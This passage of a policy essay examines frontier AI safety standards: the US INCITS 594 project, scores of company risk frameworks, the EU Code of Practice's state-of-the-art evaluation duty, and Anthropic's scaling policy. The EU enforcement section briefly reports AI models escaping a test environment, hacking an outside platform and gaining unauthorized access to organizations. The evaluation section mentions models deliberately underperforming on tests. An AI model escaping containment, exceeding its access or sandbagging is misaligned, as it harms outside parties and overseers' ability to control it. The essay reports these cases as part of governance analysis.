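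In September 2025 the Forum tried to get this material into a formal standard. NIST was preparing a "zero draft" on how to test and evaluate AI. For each zero draft, NIST publishes a concept paper, collects comments, writes and revises a draft, and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. The standards body therefore starts with a fairly detailed text that many people have already criticized.

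The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, based on the practices in its own reports. It argued mainly that such models are much harder to specify than narrow ones. A program that detects pneumonia in X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might be able to do. The Forum also wanted the draft to go to the AI committee of ISO and the IEC, so that it could become an international standard.

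The formal standard that followed in 2026 is a separate project of INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), dated 16 June, invited industry, government, academia and civil society to work on the project, INCITS 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The project covers the whole risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems, with advanced cyber and biological threats as its main examples.

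The Forum is clearly close to the project, although ANSI does not trace the project to the Forum's comments in its notices. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the work in the announcement and moderated a panel about it in July, with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. The program, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on the risk management processes that leading developers have published.

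The program also calls the framework "newly approved", as does a 22 June notice from ANSI (2026). ANSI was still recruiting people to write the standard six days earlier, so the approval presumably covered the project rather than a finished text. INCITS does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, so the standard's requirements are unknown.

It is also unclear who is writing them. An April 2024 list of participants in the parent committee, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, includes Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, NIST, the NSA and John Deere, but not Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Some of the last four may have joined since, and the Forum can speak for them even if they haven't. The same committee represents the United States on the AI committee of ISO and the IEC, so a text that Americans agree on could later become an international proposal.

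### Scoring what would be codified

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues that adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework that never mentions a criterion scores 0% on it, and one that partially addresses it scores 25%.

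The total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, and no other company reached 25%.

The researchers also calculated what a framework would score if it combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
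| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (measuring risks and setting limits) | 17% | 39% |

The four parts count equally, so the composite scores (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) / 4, or about 54%. Some passages of the paper give 51%, which comes from using 28% instead of 39% for analysis and evaluation.

The gap between 18% and 54% matters for INCITS 594 because the committee could codify current practice in two ways. It could write down what a typical framework contains, or it could collect the best existing provision on each topic, which would score three times as high. At least one company has already adopted each provision in that collection, so it would be difficult to call any of them unrealistic. It is less certain whether one company could adopt all of them together, because no company has tried.

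Even the composite would have important gaps, and a standard that only codified existing frameworks would have the same ones. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research that they hoped to do.

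The scores should be interpreted carefully, as the researchers say. They call their criteria an aspirational benchmark, so a low score partly reflects the gap between AI and industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Aviation also learned from a long series of accidents, and its practices may not all suit a field with so little accident data.

A low score also doesn't prove that a company behaves badly. The researchers read only the frameworks and gave no credit for model reports, published research or unpublished internal work. A company might test its models thoroughly but say little about it, perhaps because its lawyers prefer fewer written commitments. A company can also do less than its framework promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Companies also get credit for having a threshold,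 even one set far too high to be useful.

Raters also disagree. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, used a broader set of measures and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. I trust the general pattern more than the ranking.

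### A clause that could weaken over time

Some provisions could do harm if a standard made them permanent. In its comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum recommended assessing "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is sensible up to a point, because a model that repeats what is in chemistry textbooks adds little danger, and a test that ignored the textbooks would exaggerate the danger.

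Risk can accumulate when the baseline includes other companies' latest models. Suppose a standard allows a release if the model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon by no more than three percentage points over the best tool available. If ten companies then release models in turn, each raising that chance by two points over the last, every release complies, but the novice's chance rises by 20 points in total. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. A committee could prevent such weakening by fixing the baseline at a certain date or by also limiting total risk, though total risk would be harder to estimate.

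### Comparison with older standards

ANSI's report on the July meeting, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), says that frontier AI risk assessment "builds on decades of existing practice". The Forum had told NIST that frontier frameworks were a novel instrument. Both descriptions are partly right, judging by *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, including one for medical devices.

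Unlike the general standards, the frameworks named specific dangers, tied safeguards to capability thresholds and sometimes provided for outsiders to stress-test a model. The standards are more systematic. They require an organization to define what it means by risk, justify its criteria, give the people responsible enough resources and check whether its controls work. The frameworks often left these things unstated.

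The most serious omission is a link between the companies' thresholds and risk, which the standards define as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. A company may find that its model can help with a certain step in making a pathogen, but this alone doesn't establish how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. If one company sets its threshold at that step and another at a later one, nobody can tell which accepts more risk. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require companies to connect thresholds to severity and likelihood, and to explain how they handle uncertainty.

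That would be an improvement, but it goes beyond current practice and might be hard to do honestly. A company could satisfy the requirement with a made-up probability. The committee would probably have to start by asking for an explanation that outsiders can criticize, and ask for numbers once someone knows how to produce them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* offers a way to decide which requirements can go into a standard now. It sorts unresolved problems into three groups: those on which experts lack a scientific consensus, those where new AI practices conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone roughly agrees but companies have not done the work. For example, methods for anticipating how people might misuse a general-purpose model are still immature, while publishing documentation of a model's intended uses and limits is a familiar practice that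 companies have adopted unevenly.

A committee could reasonably require the documentation today and leave the choice of misuse-prediction method open. Where AI practice conflicts with older standards, the committee would have to choose between them, but committees exist to settle such disagreements. The paper warns, however, that researchers may have barely explored a topic with few listed problems, so a short list doesn't show that the topic is ready to be standardized.

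Much of this literature comes from a small group of people. Marta Ziosi co-wrote the Oxford comparison, the list of open problems and the interview study with Huw Roberts, and people from SaferAI worked on two of the three. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker support than it may look.

### Leaving the leading edge to others

Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO and similar bodies keep to higher-level rules, especially about processes and management, while government AI safety institutes and industry consortia write the detailed technical specifications and update them as needed. For instance, a formal standard might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and a safety institute would specify which tests are currently effective.

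Their interviewees described a system that is slow for reasons that are hard to fix. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Inviting more people makes the process fairer but slower, because newcomers reopen questions that the committee had nearly settled. ISO and the IEC have a fast track for documents that outsiders have already written, but these documents get less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own text adopted.

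Participation in standards work is also uneven. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. OpenAI and some other advanced AI companies were largely absent because they had little tradition of such work and no technical need for it. If that is still true, INCITS 594 could draw heavily on the published policies of companies whose engineers don't take part in the drafting and so can't explain them.

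Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models, and they do not claim that their findings apply to every AI issue. Part of the argument applies poorly to catastrophic risks. Countries disagree about what fairness means, and one interviewee said a common American test for discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. But hardly anyone disputes that an AI model should not help build biological weapons. How much of that risk to accept, and for what benefits, is still a question of values, but probably a narrower one. The argument about speed applies at least as strongly to catastrophic risks, since fairness researchers could draw on years of work on earlier systems.

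The proposed division of labor also has a weakness, because the fast organizations include the Frontier Model Forum, which is supported by the companies that the standard would govern. If the formal standard requires only "adequate" testing and the Forum defines "adequate", those companies will in effect decide what testing they must do. Government institutes could define such terms instead, although Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with the standards bodies seemed weak.

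### Five to ten doublings

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of its tasks involve software. If the trend holds while a committee works for m months, task length grows by a factor of

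2^(m / 3.6)

| Time to write the standard | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 36 months | 10 | About 1,000 times |

Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Multiplying 27 hours by 32 gives 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and multiplying it by 1,024 gives nearly 14 years of full-time work.

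I would not take the larger figure literally. Trends like this can slow down, and METR already finds the newest models hard to measure. Task length also doesn't measure danger, and a US committee may work faster than ISO. But even if the trend were much slower, models would be quite different by the time the committee finished its standard. They would keep changing after publication, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. At METR's rate, task length would double nearly 17 times in five years, growing by a factor of about 100,000. This mainly shows that capability-dependent rules should not stay fixed for that long.

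Some requirements would age much faster than others. A standard that treated a model as safe if it failed a particular biology exam would be useless once every model passed. A rule that developers must test before each release, keep the results and let an outsider examine them could last for many years. The calculation therefore supports Roberts and Ziosi's preference for general process requirements. But a company can follow every step of such a process and still release a dangerous model, so the choice of tests would need frequent updating elsewhere.

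### A minimum for the whole industry

The best argument for codifying current practice is that many developers do not follow it. A company without a framework, or with one that scores 8%, could adopt a published standard more easily than write its own policy. Common terms would also let customers and regulators compare companies, which is difficult while each uses its own thresholds. A standard would also help auditors, because an outside evaluator in Illinois who has only the developer's own framework can report that the developer broke a commitment, but has no agreed basis for saying that the commitment was too weak.

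A voluntary standard won't reach every developer that lags on safety, though. A developer that ignored the Seoul commitments can also ignore INCITS 594, and SB 53's main duties do not apply to a company with less than $500 million in revenue, however capable its models. The companies most likely to adopt the standard already do most of what it requires. They may come to treat it as the most they need to do, because a safety team that wants to go further may find the expense harder to justify once the company is certified.

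CSIS illustrates the limits of voluntary conduct with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model to a limited group of vetted organizations because of the model's ability to find security flaws. The decision was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but no authority could have compelled it, and another company might have released the model. Codifying the usual contents of a framework would not change this unless the standard also specified when a developer must hold a model back and someone had the power to enforce that requirement.

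American courts have long held that an industry's usual practice does not settle what counts as reasonable care. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Without working radios, their crews missed the storm warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one company routinely supplied its tugs with radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the two tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

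Under this rule, a developer could comply with INCITS 594 and still be negligent. Compliance would be useful evidence of reasonable care, but a court could find that the standard required too little. The radios were already cheap and reliable, however, so the ruling does not require anyone to use a precaution that has not yet been invented. Many of the provisions in SaferAI's composite would be a closer parallel, because one or two AI developers already use them and the rest have neglected them.

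Even then, an injured person would have to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. That was fairly easy with a storm warning, but it would be much harder to prove that a better threshold or an independent risk officer would have stopped an attack. A court also acts only after someone has suffered a loss, which helps little if the loss is a pandemic. Legislators could at least leave open whether following the standard is enough, by treating it as a minimum and not giving companies immunity from lawsuits merely for following it.

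## The EU Code of Practice and its state-of-the-art requirement

Under California's SB 53, a developer mostly has to keep the promises in its own safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a framework, but developers that sign it must test their models with methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond what AI companies already accept as best practice. The Code does not list the methods that qualify, so the requirement can become stricter as research advances without being redrafted. This only works if someone can say what the state of the art is when a company releases a model.

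### From the Act to the Code

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It puts extra duties on "providers" (companies that place a model on the EU market) whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate and secure their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

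The evaluation duty requires providers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements conflict slightly, because people usually standardize a protocol after using it for a while, and by then researchers may have a better one.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice until formal European standards are ready. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments, and published the Code on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter's text with a statement from the chairs, who had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

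According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

### Who signed and why

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code could harm AI innovation in Europe. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the 21 are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so signing the safety chapter required little of them.

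Signing gives a company a recognized way to prove that it complies with the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove compliance by other methods. These benefits are weaker than the presumption of compliance that comes with a formal European standard, and a signatory that ignores the Code gains nothing from having signed. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties under the Act as the signatories, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

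Companies also had a reason to help write the Code, because the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code existed by August 2025 (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. A report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), matches these powers to Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, whereas California can seek $1 million per violation.

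### Three terms in place of a list

The Code relies on three terms whose content changes over time.

| Term | Definition | Where the Code uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Best practice** | What is "accepted amongst providers" as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at the time | No measure requires it by name. It is one way of being "appropriate", and Measure 10.1 has companies keep their reasons for relying on it. |
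| **State of the art** | Whatever is at the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", ahead of best practice | The safety framework (Commitment 1), model evaluations (Measure 3.2), risk modeling (3.3) and risk estimation (3.4) |
| **Appropriate** | Suitable and necessary, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer | Risk scenarios (2.2), monitoring after release (3.5), safety mitigations (5.1) and security mitigations (6.2) |

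Risk modeling means working out the steps by which a model could lead to a disaster, and risk estimation means judging how likely and how severe that disaster would be. The Code is therefore strictest about how companies measure risk. For safeguards, a company may sometimes rely on what its competitors do, although a recital (an introductory clause that guides interpretation) says that appropriate safeguards will "often" have to be at least state of the art.

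The Code is more specific where practice was mature. For cybersecurity, an appendix lists multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks and other familiar measures. Companies must also be able to resist non-state attackers comparable to a team of about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. Deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

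Some of the Code's requirements can loosen over time. Its security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so companies can stop protecting more of their older models as downloadable ones improve. This is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing, but it also means that the least cautious developer with a strong model can, by releasing its weights, influence how much security everyone else needs.

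### Equal safety by other means

A company may depart from the usual method if it can show that its own works at least as well. Another recital states the general rule that if a company demonstrates "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient alternative means, others should recognize the innovation as advancing the state of the art and consider adopting it. Measure 6.2 contains a similar operative rule for security. A company that skips a listed measure must achieve the same objective another way and justify the choice in its report to the AI Office.

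The security version is fairly easy to apply. If the listed measure is a particular kind of access control, an expert can try to break both that control and the company's substitute. Equal *safety* is harder to demonstrate. Suppose a company wants to use an automated test instead of a costly trial with human volunteers. It can check whether the two methods gave similar results for past models, but the next model may have abilities that only the trial would reveal. Nobody can observe the outcome that matters, which is how many attacks each method would prevent.

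### One evaluation, step by step

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with making biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

1. The company writes scenarios, such as a novice with a small laboratory trying to grow a pathogen, and gathers outside evidence about them.
2. It chooses tests. The Code's examples include question sets, practical tasks, red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, to find abilities that nobody thought to look for.
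3. It tries to get the model's best performance, which the Code calls elicitation. Engineers may fine-tune the model, give it tools or let it think longer. They must at least match what a realistic attacker could do and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.
4. It gives a qualified team enough access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
5. It brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or a genuine search finds nobody qualified.
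6. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
7. It sends the AI Office a report with the results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a justification for the release.

An inspector could verify much of this from records. The dispute is likely to be about steps 2 and 3, whose methods must be at least state of the art.

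Suppose the company has set its tier at solving 50% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and sets its limit at 40% to leave a margin. Its engineers get a score of 33%, so the company releases the model. But two months earlier, a university group had published a fine-tuning method that adds about 15 points to the scores of similar models. With that method the model would score about 48%, and the company would have to add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead. The release therefore depends on whether the university's method was part of the state of the art.

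The company could argue that this is one unreviewed paper, that none of its competitors uses the method, and that the method might not work on a different model. A critic could answer that competitors' methods are only best practice, and that attackers can read the paper too. The critic reads the Code better, at least if the company could have tried the method in a few days. The company would have a much stronger case if the paper had appeared the night before the release.

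A company may also have to revisit a finished assessment when new evaluation methods are published. Measure 7.6 requires it to update its report if such methods materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Even without new methods, it must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months if they have changed.

### Who decides what counts

Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to settle such a dispute. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026), a policy memo published in April, proposes an answer. Its 17 authors come mainly from research institutes and nonprofits, and they discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025.

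Eder and colleagues base their main argument on the two definitions. Best practice is whatever providers accept, so if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, acceptance by providers cannot be what makes a method state of the art. They propose settling this through scientific debate among a wider group that includes academics, civil society and independent experts. Companies can still contribute, and often will, but their methods have to pass the same scrutiny as anyone else's, for example through peer review or an independent attempt to reproduce the results.

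The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second is more of a policy choice. The Code's definition does not mention experts, so a regulator could decide the matter itself. It would still have to consult someone, though, and the companies are the most obvious ones to ask.

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by The Future Society, which co-published the memo, explains the three criteria a method would have to meet.

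- **Availability:** Providers can feasibly adopt it. A method that is purely aspirational does not qualify. The inventor need not publish everything if full disclosure would be dangerous or make the method useless.
- **Proportionality:** It offers a good balance of effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or very uncertain, a more burdensome method may be justified.
- **Verifiability:** Outsiders can check the claims made for it, which requires clear documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

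In the fine-tuning dispute, the method is available because anyone can read the paper, and it costs little to try. The remaining question is whether another group has reproduced the result. That is much narrower than asking whether the method is "at the forefront", and a competent laboratory might answer it in weeks.

The criteria would be less decisive for human uplift studies. Researchers know how to run them and outsiders can check the statistics, but the studies are slow and expensive, so two experts who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the burden is proportionate.

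To keep the answers current, the memo proposes a three-step process. The AI Office and others would first monitor where existing methods fall short. Anyone could then submit evidence for a better method through a secure channel. Finally, the AI Office would assess the evidence, with help from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, and announce any change. The Future Society also recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Signatories can already hear about changes through a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, but a register would also inform everyone else.

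The availability criterion excludes aspirational methods, so the state-of-the-art requirement differs from a technology-forcing rule like the 1970 exhaust limits. It is closer to the ruling in *The T.J. Hooper*, which concerned radios that the tug owners could easily have bought.

### Three German yardsticks

German law has long distinguished three levels of technical precaution, and the middle one, *Stand der Technik*, is usually translated as "state of the art".

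| Yardstick | What settles it | A law that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | The prevailing view among practitioners | The 1968 law on the safety of work equipment |
| State of the art | The most advanced methods that appear workable in practice, even if few people use them | The Federal Immission Control Act, on air pollution and noise |
| State of science and technology | The latest scientific knowledge about what precaution is necessary | The Atomic Energy Act |

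The Federal Constitutional Court compared them in its August 1978 decision on the Kalkar fast breeder reactor (volume 49 of its official reports). A lower court had doubted that parliament had decided clearly enough whether to allow such reactors. The Constitutional Court upheld the law, including its reference to the state of science and technology.

The court held that under the third standard, an operator must take whatever precautions are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge. If engineers cannot yet build them, the authorities must refuse the permit rather than accept a lesser precaution.

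The court accepted that some risks are so remote that, by the standard of practical reason, everyone has to live with them. Requiring perfect safety would have ruled out almost any technology. The court also defended open-ended terms, reasoning that rigid rules would hold back both technical progress and the protection of people's rights. The Code avoids a fixed list for much the same reason.

The Code's definition of "state of the art" is hard to place in the German scheme. It requires more than the first yardstick, general acceptance, which amounts only to best practice. The word "research" in the definition suggests the third, but the availability criterion in the memo by Eder and colleagues would put it firmly in the second. EU courts interpret EU terms independently of German categories, so this comparison can clarify the choice but not settle it.

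A standard can limit the methods a company must use without limiting the risk it must avoid. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. A company that used every available safeguard and still found the risk too high would have to wait, as the reactor's operator would have. This is the closest the Code comes to Kalkar. But a German reactor needed a state permit before it could operate, whereas an AI company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and then judges whether it has met them. The AI Office can challenge that judgment, but usually after it sees a report, which may arrive on the day of release or, in some cases, up to 15 business days later.

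### Uncertainty, staffing and drift

Companies can reasonably complain that they do not know exactly what the law requires. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code imposes extensive obligations but leaves several questions open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The firm adds that this gives providers some leeway, so the uncertainty is not entirely bad for them. A company can protect itself to some extent by recording why it chose each method, as Measure 10.1 requires, but it will still be hard to predict whether the AI Office will accept those reasons.

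A more detailed code would have been more predictable, but probably wrong within a year or two. A better remedy for unpredictability is fast, public guidance, which requires expert staff. The Kalkar court similarly noted that authorities applying the lowest of the German yardsticks can ask what most practitioners think, but once the law refers to the state of the art, they have to work through the experts' disagreements themselves.

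The AI Office may struggle to do this. When enforcement began, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2025, the Code's chairs had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They had also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier, which is the first step in the memo's proposed process. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

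If the AI Office cannot judge methods itself, it will be tempted to ask what the leading companies do, and "state of the art" will again come to mean best practice. Most of the relevant evidence is inside those companies, and outsiders often cannot test the most capable models before release. The Code also started fairly close to company documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford report, searched for precedents for the Code's safety measures and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of them. The numbering shows that it examined an earlier draft with 16 safety commitments, which the final version reduced to ten. A passage in a policy doesn't prove that a company does what it describes, and the report disclaims any judgment about compliance. But the findings suggest that most of the Code's topics were familiar to the industry,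 so the state-of-the-art requirement is the main thing that might take companies beyond current practice.

Companies also have a financial reason not to advance the state of the art, because a company that publishes a better but more expensive test may have to run it on all its own models from then on. American carmakers had much the same reason to hold back before 1970. Letting outsiders advance the state of the art weakens this incentive, provided they have enough access and money to do the research.

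The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world. Better staffing would not fix this scientific problem quickly. Without such evidence, experts may call the newest or most elaborate method the state of the art when a simpler one works as well.

### How far companies fell short in 2025

In December 2025, four months after the duties took effect, an outside panel judged that companies' safety practices fell short of the Code. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using evidence collected up to 8 November. The table also shows whether each company had signed the Safety and Security chapter, according to the Commission's list.

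| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| xAI | D | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D+ | D- | No |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | No |
| DeepSeek | D | D | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | No |

The panel found that companies still lacked basic elements such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. The gaps are clearest in external testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged that outside evaluators faced limits on what they could publish before a release, and Google DeepMind said that it paid its evaluators. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company. The AI Office may also have to decide whether a fee for one evaluation counts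 as financial dependence. If it does, companies will need someone else to pay for independent evaluations.

These grades don't measure compliance. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant commitments as background and told them not to treat it as a scoring sheet. Many indicators, such as watermarking and support for outside research, have little to do with the Safety and Security chapter. The evidence was mostly public, so a company that did good work in private could score badly, as it could in SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI policy, and one panelist, Jessica Newman, later co-wrote the Eder memo.

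Signatories did better on average, but this is weak evidence that signing improved anything. The top three had already led the previous edition, and signing the Code was one of the 35 indicators. The specific gaps are more informative than the letter grades because several involve things the Code clearly requires, regardless of the state of the art.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the Commission did not say which companies received them. Mätzler, who represents AI providers and found the supervision before August very cooperative, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests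 for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Several incidents had made the questions urgent. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

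In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

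Legal experts disagree about how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). One likely difficulty is that the incidents happened during internal testing, while most of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. The Code is broader, because signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Signatories may therefore have promised more than the Commission can compel from companies that have not signed.

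As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or recalled a model under these rules, or to have ruled publicly on whether any evaluation was state of the art, so companies still have no official decision to compare their methods with.

The text of the safety chapter does not appear to have changed either. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance in between. In October 2026, DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, published guidance titled *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It draws on best practices from other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist, which companies can fairly easily compare with their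 organization charts. Model evaluation needs similar guidance more urgently, but a checklist of tests would be harder to write and would go out of date much sooner.

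## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: requirements set in advance and later revised

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for AI models it had not yet built. The company promised not to train or release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it had safeguards to match. The policy was an anticipatory standard that Anthropic wrote for itself and that no outsider could enforce. Anthropic met the first demanding set of requirements in 2025. In February 2026 it turned the hardest remaining requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and that November it announced that it had reached one of the thresholds those requirements were meant for.

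### The 2023 design

Like the company frameworks that followed it, the policy tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic grouped its safeguards against misuse of models and theft of their weights into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more capable ones. If the safeguards weren't ready when a model needed them, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

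Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models at those levels would need. The Orange Book had been similarly vague about what lay "beyond A1", but it attached no duty to that level, whereas Anthropic promised to stop at a threshold it would define later.

In the post announcing the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to build safeguards in time and that other companies would copy it. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments to act. Anthropic already suspected that no company could meet the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those levels applied.

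The promise to pause also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces this clause through the policy's early versions. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, although Anthropic would then have to press the US government to step in.

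### Trouble with measurement

On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes several shortfalls in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

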